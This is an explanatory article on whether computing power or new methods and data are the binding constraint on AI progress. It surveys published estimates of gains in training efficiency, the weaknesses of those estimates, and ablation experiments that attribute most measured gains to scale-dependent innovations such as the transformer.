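# Whether compute or ideas are the binding constraint on AI progress

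## What compute and ideas are, and what it means for one to be binding

Artificial intelligence has progressed because developers have used more computing power to build and run their systems, and because they have found better methods and better data, which let the same computing power achieve more. The two have advanced together since about 2012, when neural networks running on graphics chips began to win image-recognition contests, so it is hard to tell which one limits progress. Some researchers think that good ideas are plentiful and that the supply of chips limits which ones anyone can test and use. Others think that better methods account for as much of the progress as chips do, and would keep coming without more chips. The answer affects how much export controls on chips can slow a country's developers, and how fast AI might advance if AI systems took over the research.

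### The inputs

Compute is the quantity of calculation that goes into an AI system. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and use it in three ways. Training compute goes into the run that produces a finished model. During that run, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until the model predicts its training examples well. Experiment compute goes into testing methods before and alongside that run, mostly on smaller models. The finished model uses inference compute each time it answers someone.

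Much of the dispute depends on experiment compute, which is the kind outsiders see least. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, explained in a 2026 newsletter essay that it matters because developers don't know whether an innovation will work in a large run until they have scaled it up. The essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

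"Ideas" is a looser word. It covers algorithms, meaning the layout of the network and the procedure for training it. The standard example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which began replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, in 2017. The word also covers data, though not all data is clearly an idea. A clever filter for web pages is one, but thousands of worked answers from paid experts are closer to a raw material, and the leading companies spend billions of dollars on data. Epoch AI suspects that better data has contributed more to efficiency than better algorithms have. Researchers think of changes to both and judge which ones to test. People in the field call skill at that judgement research taste.

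Some ideas do not save compute in any easily measurable way. Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives the examples of training on human ratings of answers, handling images and sound, and the long written reasoning that recent models do before they reply. These changed what models could do or what people would use them for, so they mostly won't show up in a measure of efficiency.

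### Measuring an idea in units of compute

When an idea does save compute, researchers measure its benefit by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to produce the same benefit without the idea. Henry Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, explains that a gain of 2 means a model reaches the same loss (its error in predicting text) with half the compute.

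Suppose a developer's usual method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain test score, and a new method needs 5 × 10²³. The compute-equivalent gain is 10²⁴ ÷ (5 × 10²³) = 2. If the developer spends 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method, the model will do as well as one trained with the old method on 2 × 10²⁴. That larger figure is the effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. A year later, the developer triples the training compute and adds a second, unrelated innovation with a gain of 1.5. The combined efficiency gain is 2 × 1.5 = 3 and training compute is 3 × 10²⁴, so effective compute is 9 × 10²⁴. That is nine times the original 10²⁴, with compute and ideas each contributing a factor of three.

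Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the same point in dollars in a 2025 passage that Byrnes quotes. With an innovation that has a multiplier of 2, a result on a coding task that used to cost $10 million costs $5 million. Amodei added, in a line that Josephson cites, that companies put the savings into training a smarter model and typically spend more than before. A good idea therefore tends to raise the demand for chips, so treating compute and ideas as rival inputs is a little too simple.

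The multiplication in the example also assumes that each innovation is scale-invariant, meaning that it gives the same gain in a small run as in a large one, but many innovations are not. Josephson's example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. Its inventors tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not scarce, and it seemed to offer little. As models grew, it became a standard part of several large ones. The benefit of a scale-dependent innovation like this appears only once somebody has bought the chips for a large model, so there is no clean way to say how much of the benefit is due to the idea.

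Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, complicates the measure in a different way. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute, which looks like a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency. But that calculation leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, and distillation doesn't let a developer surpass the best available teacher.

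### Three meanings of "binding"

In economics, a constraint binds if loosening it would improve the result. In AI, the binding constraint is the input that would speed developers up most if they had somewhat more of it today. As a rough test, a researcher is short of compute if they could make full use of a computer ten times as large within hours, and short of ideas if they would not know what to do with it. The answer depends on prices and can change within a few years.

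People also call an input "binding" when the other inputs cannot make up for a lack of it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether compute is binding in this sense. A software intelligence explosion would be a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI algorithms, and so produce better AI systems, with no additional hardware. The paper considers the objection that progress requires compute-heavy experiments, so that beyond some point no amount of extra research effort would speed it up without more compute. That could be true in the future even if developers now lack ideas more than compute.

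Another question is which input explains past progress. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes roughly 45% of progress in image classification to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

The three questions can have different answers for the same company. Suppose a firm's training compute has grown 1,000-fold in ten years while its methods have become ten times as efficient. Its effective compute has grown 10,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that multiply, compute supplied three quarters of that growth, so it contributed more than ideas to the firm's past progress. But if the firm's next data centre is two years away and will cost $10 billion, while a change in its training data might double efficiency after a few weeks of tests, then at the margin the firm is short of ideas. And it needs both compute and ideas, since chips and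 methods are useless without each other. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about this firm and still disagree about whether compute or ideas is the constraint, because they are answering different questions.

Historical estimates of algorithmic progress can also include gains that came from growth in compute. Byrnes imagines a field that adopts the transformer in 2018 and then changes nothing but the size of its training runs until 2025. Because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM widens with scale, a standard calculation would show algorithmic progress throughout those seven years, although nobody had a new idea. Something like this seems to have happened. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could reproduce only a small part of the measured gains at small scale. MIT FutureTech's summary of that work, *On the Origins of Algorithmic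 Progress in AI*, concludes that growth in compute may be driving what looks like progress in algorithms.

### The case for compute

People on this side most often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and reward. Sutton argues that the biggest lesson of seventy years of AI research is that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the ...". In his account, researchers plan as though the compute available to them were fixed, so they try to improve systems by building in what humans know about the problem. This works for a while. But the price of computation keeps falling, and over a period slightly longer than a typical project, a general method that can use far more of it overtakes the hand-built one, whose complications make it harder to use the extra compute.

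His examples are well chosen. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Deep learning, which used less built-in knowledge and more computation, then beat those statistical methods.

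Sutton, though, is criticizing the practice of writing human knowledge of chess or speech into a program, not ideas in general. Search, learning by self-play and the statistical models of speech were all ideas that somebody had to come up with. In his own account, success came when cheap computation arrived "and a means was found to put it to good use", and people who see ideas as the binding constraint are talking about finding that means. The essay is good evidence about which ideas last, but much weaker evidence about whether such ideas are scarce.

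Only a stronger version of this view makes a claim about scarcity. It holds that ideas are plentiful and that researchers need compute to find the good ones. In a forum discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one commenter wrote that "'algorithmic' is just 'compute' in a trenchcoat". The commenter argues that comparing old and new methods shows how much compute the new ones save, but not what would have happened if compute had stopped growing, because researchers find new methods by running many experiments, most of which fail. The commenter's example is the shortcut connection, which lets signals skip layers of a network and which made very deep networks practical in the 2010s. Researchers had thought of it by 1989 but could not use it.

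Gwern Branwen, in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (August 2024), came to a similar view after years of holding the opposite one. He describes "the basic error I was making about algorithms being more important than compute", and partly blames research papers for it. Papers present discoveries as the result of insight and leave out the trial and error, so researchers who succeeded through luck and many runs assume that other labs succeeded by thinking. He cites AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess and Go. By his account, DeepMind arrived at it partly by tuning settings automatically over many training runs and noticing that the models improved as it removed more of the hand-designed search. A group with enough compute for only a few runs would not have seen the pattern.

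### The case for ideas

An early argument on this side was that researchers wasted compute in the late 2010s, which they would have taken care not to do if it were really scarce. In DAWNBench, a contest that Stanford opened in October 2017, entrants cut the time to train an image classifier on one type of eight-chip machine from fifteen hours to three within four months, mainly with known techniques that most researchers had not bothered to use. Part of the gain came from using a feature of newer chips properly, and image classification was by then a small problem, needing thousands of times less compute than DeepMind's Go programs. The waste therefore shows that compute was not the binding constraint on ordinary research at the time, but it doesn't show what held back the largest projects.

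Later arguments rest on measurement. The forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* (johnswentworth, 2023) begins from an OpenAI finding that the compute needed to match a 2012 image model had fallen about 44-fold in seven years. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025, compared with an older estimate of threefold. This measures catch-up, or how much less compute later developers need to reach a level that others have already reached. A high number is weaker evidence about what drives progress at the frontier, because followers can copy what the leaders worked out.

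None of this answers the point about causes. A comment under *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* puts it bluntly, saying that if the price of compute had stayed constant, "most of those clever algorithmic innovations would not have happened". The best reply I know of in this literature comes from the target of the trenchcoat remark.

The reviewer granted that algorithmic progress needs compute, but wrote that "it uses lots of compute in many small runs, not big runs". Researchers test a change on small models, extrapolate the trend, and usually know how a big run will go before they start it. On this view, most of the research would continue if the largest runs stopped.

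The reviewer's own example, the Chinchilla scaling laws, shows where this gets difficult. These laws were a 2022 correction to the balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. The reviewer counts the work behind them as small experiments, while Byrnes describes it as a very expensive series of massive training runs. Experiments are called small relative to the largest training runs, which have grown. Josephson notes that leading laboratories now call an experiment small when it uses dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, far more than an independent researcher can get.

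Much of the disagreement is about how well people can predict which ideas will work. If most ideas that look promising to a good researcher succeed, having the idea is the hard part and a few tests are enough. If promising ideas usually fail, progress consists largely of ruling them out, and whoever can run more tests moves faster.

### Engines and theories of flight

Many people reject the choice between compute and ideas. In 2023, a reader objected to the emphasis on compute in a forecast by the researcher Matthew Barnett, comparing AI to aircraft. People tried for centuries to build heavier-than-air flying machines, and aeroplanes appeared almost as soon as engines became powerful enough for their weight. The reader argued that it would still be confusing to say flying is more about engine power than about the right theory of flight, because an aeroplane needs both. Barnett agreed that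 both are necessary but maintained that compute is the bottleneck in practice, since the theories behind deep learning are fairly shallow and most progress comes from tinkering, scaling and more efficient code. The reader was addressing what progress requires, while Barnett was addressing which requirement is in short supply.

Josephson takes the middle view that "Hardware and algorithms are complements". Two inputs are complements when more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes when one can replace the other. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. Multi-query attention and compute are complements, because larger models made the idea worth having. The developer in the numerical example was treating compute and efficiency as substitutes, because doubling either one would reach the same score.

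Past data do not easily show which description fits better. A reader of *Revisiting algorithmic progress* proposed, in effect, comparing three models: one trained with 2020 methods and 100 units of compute, one with 2021 methods and 10 units, and one with 2022 methods and 1 unit. If the second model beats both of the others, balance matters and the inputs are complements. The paper's team replied that the data contain too few such combinations, because developers nearly always pair current methods with current amounts of compute. The model behind the 45% figures simply assumes that the inputs are substitutes. The team added that complementarity probably exists but would show only when one input had run far ahead of the other.

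To judge whether compute or ideas are binding, people ask what would happen without more chips, or without a particular discovery. For a discovery, the answer depends on how soon others would have supplied the same idea or an equally useful one. If ideas are abundant and compute is needed to find out which ones work, a missing paper mostly frees chips to test the next candidate, and the field loses little. If ideas that work are rare, one paper can bring progress forward by as long as the next person would have taken to find the idea.

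## Measured gains in training efficiency since 2012

Most published figures for software progress (the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given ability) come from data on released models. The data include each model's release date, training compute and some measure of its ability. In the 2026 newsletter essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho describes two ways to estimate the rate of progress from these data. One is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fit a line to their training compute over time. The slope of the line gives the rate. The other is to fit an equation linking ability, compute and time to all the models at once.

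OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in August 2025, took about the same amount of training compute, but the newer model scores much higher on MMLU, a set of about 16,000 exam questions. Nobody trained a model to that higher score with the older methods, so Epoch AI estimated how much compute it would have needed from how MMLU scores rise with compute among OpenAI's other GPT models, leaving out those that reason at length before they answer. The estimated gain in training efficiency is between twofold and fivefold a year.

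Over the five years between the two models, a twofold annual gain compounds to 32-fold, and a fivefold annual gain to about 3,100-fold. The comparison therefore leaves the total gain uncertain by a factor of about 100.

### Estimates up to 2023

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI reported that the compute needed to train an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. They re-implemented popular open-source classifiers and measured how much compute each needed to reach that level. They also found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation model with 61 times less training compute, a gain of nearly fourfold a year.

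Ege Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) brought in the statistical approach, also for image recognition, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied it to text. They began with a scaling law, a formula for how a language model's loss L falls as developers add parameters (N) and training data (D):

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains however large the model and its data become, and A, B, α and β are constants. The team represented software progress by replacing N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so a billion parameters in 2020 are equivalent to more than a billion in 2015. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data.

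"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates efficiency gains from about 230 models dating from 2012 to 2023, using their loss on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Training efficiency therefore grew about 2.7-fold a year, which later writers round to threefold.

Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the trend gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. This is an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues point out that they did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. They compare the estimated gain with a rise of about a million-fold in physical compute. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute then accounts for slightly under two thirds of the growth in effective compute, even though the study is known for its large estimate of algorithmic progress.

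### Estimates since 2025

For a MIRI study, Aaron Scher scored models from 2023 to 2025 on an index of ten benchmarks (standard tests) and measured the fall in compute needed to reach each of a dozen levels of ability. His 16-fold figure is the median across those levels, and his 60-fold figure is a weighted average. The estimates for individual levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year.

The 30,000-fold level shows how the order of model releases can distort measured efficiency gains. Grok 3, for which xAI used a very large amount of compute, happened to reach it first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took far less compute by Epoch AI's estimate, came out about a week later. Treating that difference as progress would wrongly imply that training became ten times as efficient in a week.

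Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that such scattered results were evidence against the method, and that they depended heavily on Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model. Scher removed both models and still got a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold, and Shah withdrew the second objection. Their forecasts were similar. When asked, in effect, how much less compute would be needed a year later to match a Chinese model released in September 2025, Scher said 20-fold less and Shah said about 13-fold less. Scher's overall estimate for catch-up is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

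Benchmarks also go out of date. Models soon score near the maximum, so no one test covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, which lets them compare two models that never took the same test. They then related capability C to training compute F:

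C = k log F + b

Here k is the capability gained from a given proportional increase in compute, and b is the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The team measured k within three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each generation share data and methods and differ mainly in size. The average value of k was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

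Twelve Llama models are too few for a reliable estimate of k. Llama 2 alone gives fourfold a year and Llama 3.1 alone gives twentyfold, while the full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. Other methods in the same paper also disagree. Estimating k from every model with known compute gives 2.7-fold to 3.5-fold, a simple regression gives 20-fold, and drawing lines gives a median of 10-fold, with individual results ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold.

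Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured ability by time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that AI systems complete half the time. They estimated how steeply the horizon rises with training compute within two families of models. They then calculated how fast effective compute must have grown to produce the observed trend, and divided out the growth in actual training compute. A horizon that doubles every seven months requires effective compute to grow roughly 14-fold a year. If training compute contributes a factor of about four, software contributes the remaining 3.5. The 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37.

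In February 2026, Ho told Epoch AI's readers that his best guess was a 10-fold gain in training efficiency per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though he said this guess might change from day to day. That September, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues listed annual gains of 3-, 3.5- and 10-fold side by side in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and noted that compute estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain.

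| Estimate | Models | Measure of ability | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Matching AlexNet | 1.7-fold | none given |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language models, 2012–2023 | Loss on text | 3-fold | 2 to 6 (95%) |
| MIRI | Language models, 2023–2025 | Index of ten benchmarks | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Language models, mostly recent | Combined scale of 38 benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
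| Whitfill and colleagues | Language models, 2019–2025 | Time horizon | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 (95%) |
| Epoch AI | Recent language models | Judgement from all the evidence | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

Ho is somewhat reassured that different approaches all find efficiency gains of several-fold a year. But the approaches are less independent than they look, because the three 2025 studies all rely on Epoch AI's compute estimates, and two of them derive the effect of compute partly from the same Llama 3.1 models. The evidence rules out very slow progress in reaching old benchmark scores, but it can't distinguish a threefold yearly gain from a tenfold one.

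### Weaknesses in the data

Leading developers often keep their training compute secret, so many important models are missing from the data or included only as estimates. This particularly distorts the line-drawing approach, which selects the model with the least compute at each capability level and so tends to pick models whose compute has been underestimated. Early versions of Scher's analysis showed efficiency gains of about 200-fold a year until he corrected a couple of wrong entries. Ho and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. If that gain were repeated every month, efficiency would rise 5¹²-fold, or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

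Developers can also train for the tests. If newer models do better on popular benchmarks than on real work, efficiency has improved less than the scores suggest. To check this, *Rosetta Stone* compares benchmarks on which leading developers publish results with benchmarks they ignore. Models looked 0.12 units better on the first group, about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but developers may still train for exam-like questions in general, which would raise scores on both groups.

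Post-training is a larger gap. This is what developers do to a model after its main training run, such as tuning it to follow instructions or rewarding it for correct solutions. Companies publish very little about how much compute it takes. The 2024 study left post-training out altogether. Scher's scores reflect the gains from post-training, but his compute figures leave out the compute it used, which he thinks was under 10% of the main run's for most of his models.

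Post-training also moves some of the expense from training to use. Scher compares two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second came out seven and a half months later, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. It cost more to run because it writes out much longer reasoning before it answers. Shah argues that training compute was a fair proxy for the cost of a given ability until reasoning models arrived. But the two Qwen models were close in ability before post-training, so longer answers cannot account for the whole gain.

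### Whitfill's objection

The statistical estimates have a more basic problem because the 2024 equation gives every developer the same software quality in a given year, which is plainly false. Whitfill (2025) works out the consequences of this error in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*.

If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, their models do better for both reasons. The equation has no term for the difference in methods, so its estimate of compute's effect includes the benefit of better methods. Growth in compute then appears to explain too much of the improvement over the years, and the estimate of software progress comes out too low. The bias can also run the other way. A developer with excellent methods may already lead the market with a modest training run and see no reason to pay for a larger one. If that is common,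 the equation underestimates the effect of compute, and the estimate of software progress comes out too high.

In Whitfill's simulations, a true improvement of 45% a year appears as 16.5% when the correlation between better methods and more data is 0.5, and as 93% when it is −0.5. He used data as the example, but the same argument applies to model size.

The best evidence on the direction of the bias comes from experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the methods fixed. They put the exponent β in the scaling law at about 0.37, whereas the 2024 study found about 0.04. A low β implies that extra data barely helps, so more of the improvement is attributed to software. Taken at face value, the gap means that the study overstated the growth rate about ninefold. Correcting the whole estimate by that factor would reduce it from threefold a year to roughly 13% a year. Whitfill calls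 this a first-pass argument because the studies differ in other ways, and the 2024 team attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data. Ho nevertheless describes the objection as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

The *Rosetta Stone* method avoids much of this problem because it measures the effect of compute within model families that share the same methods, but its results then depend entirely on a dozen Llama models.

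### Better data or better algorithms

Even an accurate rate wouldn't show what had improved. Ho compares GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. If efficiency rose 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Their designs differ in several respects, but the differences don't look large enough to account for that gain. The explanation may lie partly in scale-dependent innovations, which Gundlach and colleagues examined in controlled experiments, and partly in data.

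In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that "a large fraction (but certainly not all)" of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. In his experience in the field, few algorithmic changes in the past three years or so have had a massive effect. The main one is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, together with an extra stage of training before it, and both depend heavily on data. He considers most other changes, such as a newer optimizer and better ways of dividing a model into specialised parts, minor compared with the gains from data.

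Over the same period, developers moved from training models on raw web pages to training them on heavily filtered text, much of it generated by other models and aimed at the tasks developers care about. Epoch AI notes that Surge AI, which sells data to developers, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares the effects of updating a model's design and updating its training data. The design changes replaced GPT-2's design with that of OLMo-2, a recent open model. The data update replaced OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, with UltraFineWeb, a collection of useful text that a trained classifier picked from the whole web. Updating the data made the larger difference, although the post calls it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less.

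Nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, costs about 600 times less to train. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses how that factor breaks down: 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from code better fitted to the machines, and 8 from better data. If that split is right, the gain without hardware is 100-fold in seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year, and better data contributed the most. Other figures for the same period are higher. Cunningham and colleagues credit algorithmic progress with a 700-fold fall in the time it takes to reach GPT-2's loss.

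Millidge's case is probably stronger for estimates based on benchmarks than for the 2024 study's estimate, which is based on how well models predict Wikipedia articles. Worked solutions to exam problems should raise benchmark scores a good deal but improve Wikipedia prediction less. That may be one reason the study's estimate is lower than most of the benchmark-based ones. The study can't show whether Millidge is right, because its equation doesn't distinguish better data from better use of the same data.

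If Millidge is right, part of the recorded software progress came from better data rather than new ideas. Developers buy some of that data from experts and use compute to generate more.

### Counting the teacher's compute

Distillation can make training efficiency appear to improve greatly when it has improved little or not at all. Suppose a company uses 10²⁵ FLOP to train a large model, then trains a small one on its answers with 2 × 10²³ FLOP. If the small model does nearly as well, the usual calculation gives a 50-fold efficiency gain, because it counts only the small model's training run. But a developer starting from nothing would have to train both models, which would take slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP, plus the compute needed to generate the answers.

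Whether this is an error depends on the question. Scher includes distilled models because he wants to know how quickly followers catch up, and followers can learn from existing models unless the owners cut off access. A measure of progress at the frontier has to include the large model's compute.

Ho and colleagues' figure of 6-fold a year excludes models they believed to be distilled. Including those models lowers it to about 5-fold, so the distillation they could identify does not explain the fast rates. But developers often don't say whether they used distillation, and even some leading models may have benefited from it. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 learned partly from the larger GPT-4.5. Training text written by other models raises the same problem, and outsiders rarely know how much of it went into a model.

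### Whether the gains needed growing compute

The record shows how fast software improved while compute was growing, and contains no comparable period in which compute stood still.

In their forecasts, Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiment compute is the only thing that limits the discovery of better algorithms. On that assumption, if the growth of compute halved, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would eventually halve too. But their estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year does not depend on the assumption. They get it by removing the growth in training compute from the growth in effective compute, and the result would be the same if researchers had found every improvement without running experiments. The estimate is therefore compatible with either compute or ideas being the binding constraint.

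According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, people most want to know how far algorithms would advance if total compute stayed constant. The closest thing to a test is Ho's observation in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that software can advance for a while without larger final runs. However, the total supply of chips still grew during that year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that it is growing about 3.3-fold a year, and developers can use the additional chips for experiments and for generating data, neither of which is counted in a released model's training compute.

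## Experiments that test which innovations produced the gains

Data on released models show how fast training became more efficient, but not which changes mattered, because each new model combines many. To test a single change, researchers retrain a model without it, which they call an ablation. Gundlach and colleagues used ablations and other training runs to try to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated to 2023. Most innovations made little difference in small models. The benefits of two innovations grew with training compute, and those two explain most of the gain the team could reconstruct.

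### Ablations on a small transformer

The team began with a transformer that had the features now standard in language models but only 3.6 million parameters (GPT-3 had 175 billion). For each test they swapped one feature for an older alternative. They then retuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

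| Newer feature | Older alternative | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer's calculation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way to rescale signals | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
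| Recent learning-rate schedules | Earlier schedules | under 1.05 |

No single change doubled efficiency, and the gains overlapped. When the team restored four old features at once to imitate a transformer from about 2017, multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was only 1.33. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern transformer, multiplication predicted a 21.7-fold gain, and the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

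Removing one feature from a model tuned around it exaggerates what the feature contributed. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. For the same reason, multiplying the gains reported in separate papers is likely to overestimate total progress.

Some innovations are hard to test at this size, so the team took estimates from other papers. They credited mixture-of-experts designs, which divide part of the network into sections and use only a few of them for each piece of text, with a twofold gain. They credited better datasets with a threefold gain and better tokenizers, the programs that split text into the units a model reads, with a 1.6-fold gain. These estimates brought the total to about 76-fold, which was still 290 times too small.

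### Two lines with different slopes

The team then trained LSTMs and transformers at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best loss L that each design reached with compute C:

L − 1.9 = A / C^α

Here 1.9 is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants for each design. On logarithmic axes, the loss above 1.9 falls in a straight line, which is steeper when α is larger. The team found an α of 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The move from LSTM to transformer therefore steepened the line considerably, and later improvements to the transformer barely changed it.

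The compute-equivalent gain is the horizontal distance between two lines, so it is constant only if they are parallel. The LSTM and transformer lines spread apart as compute increases. According to the fitted constants, a 2017-style transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP matches an LSTM trained with about 6 times as much, and at 10¹⁷ FLOP the factor is about 29. The factor grows in proportion to C^(0.089/0.067 − 1), or roughly C^0.33, so every tenfold increase in compute slightly more than doubles it.

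This lets us quantify Byrnes's example of an imaginary field that adopts the transformer and then has no new ideas. Suppose the field's largest training runs grow tenfold every two years. Comparing each year's best model with an LSTM will correctly show efficiency rising by about 46% a year, while comparing the same models with the first transformer will correctly show no progress.

Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers, because the team assumes that the advantage of mixture-of-experts does not change with scale. A high measured rate therefore doesn't mean that next year's methods will be better than this year's.

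The second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide training compute (C) between a larger model and more data. In 2020, a study led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any increase into the model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and data as C^0.27. Under the Chinchilla laws of 2022, the split is more even, with parameters growing as about C^0.45 and data as C^0.55.

The team calculated this gain rather than training models to measure it. They assumed the Chinchilla formula for loss was correct, used it to calculate the loss that Kaplan's proportions would give, and worked out how much compute the Chinchilla proportions would need for the same loss. By this calculation, the gain is about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and 18-fold at 10²⁴.

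The team extended all these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP to reconstruct progress up to 2023. At that scale, the transformer contributes a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla proportions a 3.7-fold gain, and innovations whose benefits don't depend on scale a 2.6-fold gain. These multiply to a total of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, and the transformer alone accounts for 72%.

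The estimate the team set out to explain is still 6.5 times larger than this. Forethought quotes a larger total from the same work, 21,400-fold, but for 2017 to 2025, so it isn't directly comparable with either number. The paper's current figures support the modest conclusion that scale-dependent changes explain most of the progress the team could account for.

The results also imply that the rate of progress has differed between developers with different compute budgets. The team estimates that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the period, less than the 32-fold gain that a decade of Moore's law would give.

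### How reliable the reconstruction is

The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. The largest runs used on the order of 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures require extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude, and small errors in the slopes produce large errors in the estimated gain. If the true difference between the slopes is 25% smaller or larger than measured, and the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP is unchanged, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain at both ends of that range, so that finding is more reliable than the total.

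A greater worry is that the LSTMs may have been badly tuned. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers but published little about scaling LSTMs. The team tried some other settings. Adding a second layer made the LSTM worse at every size, and removing dropout improved it. Dropout, which was standard at the time, randomly switches off parts of the network during training. But the team could not search thoroughly at every scale, and better settings might make the LSTM's line steeper and shrink the transformer's advantage.

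Older results offer a rough check on the extrapolation. The smaller of the two original transformers used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, where the fitted lines imply an advantage of about 90-fold. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compared the published compute of the original transformers with that of the best rival translation systems and found a 20-fold to 50-fold advantage. Hernandez and Brown's comparison with a 2014 translation model gave 61-fold. One would expect somewhat lower figures here, because the rivals were more refined than a plain LSTM and translation is a different task. The extrapolation looks believable up to about 10¹⁹ FLOP, but nobody has trained an LSTM large enough to test the remaining three orders of magnitude.

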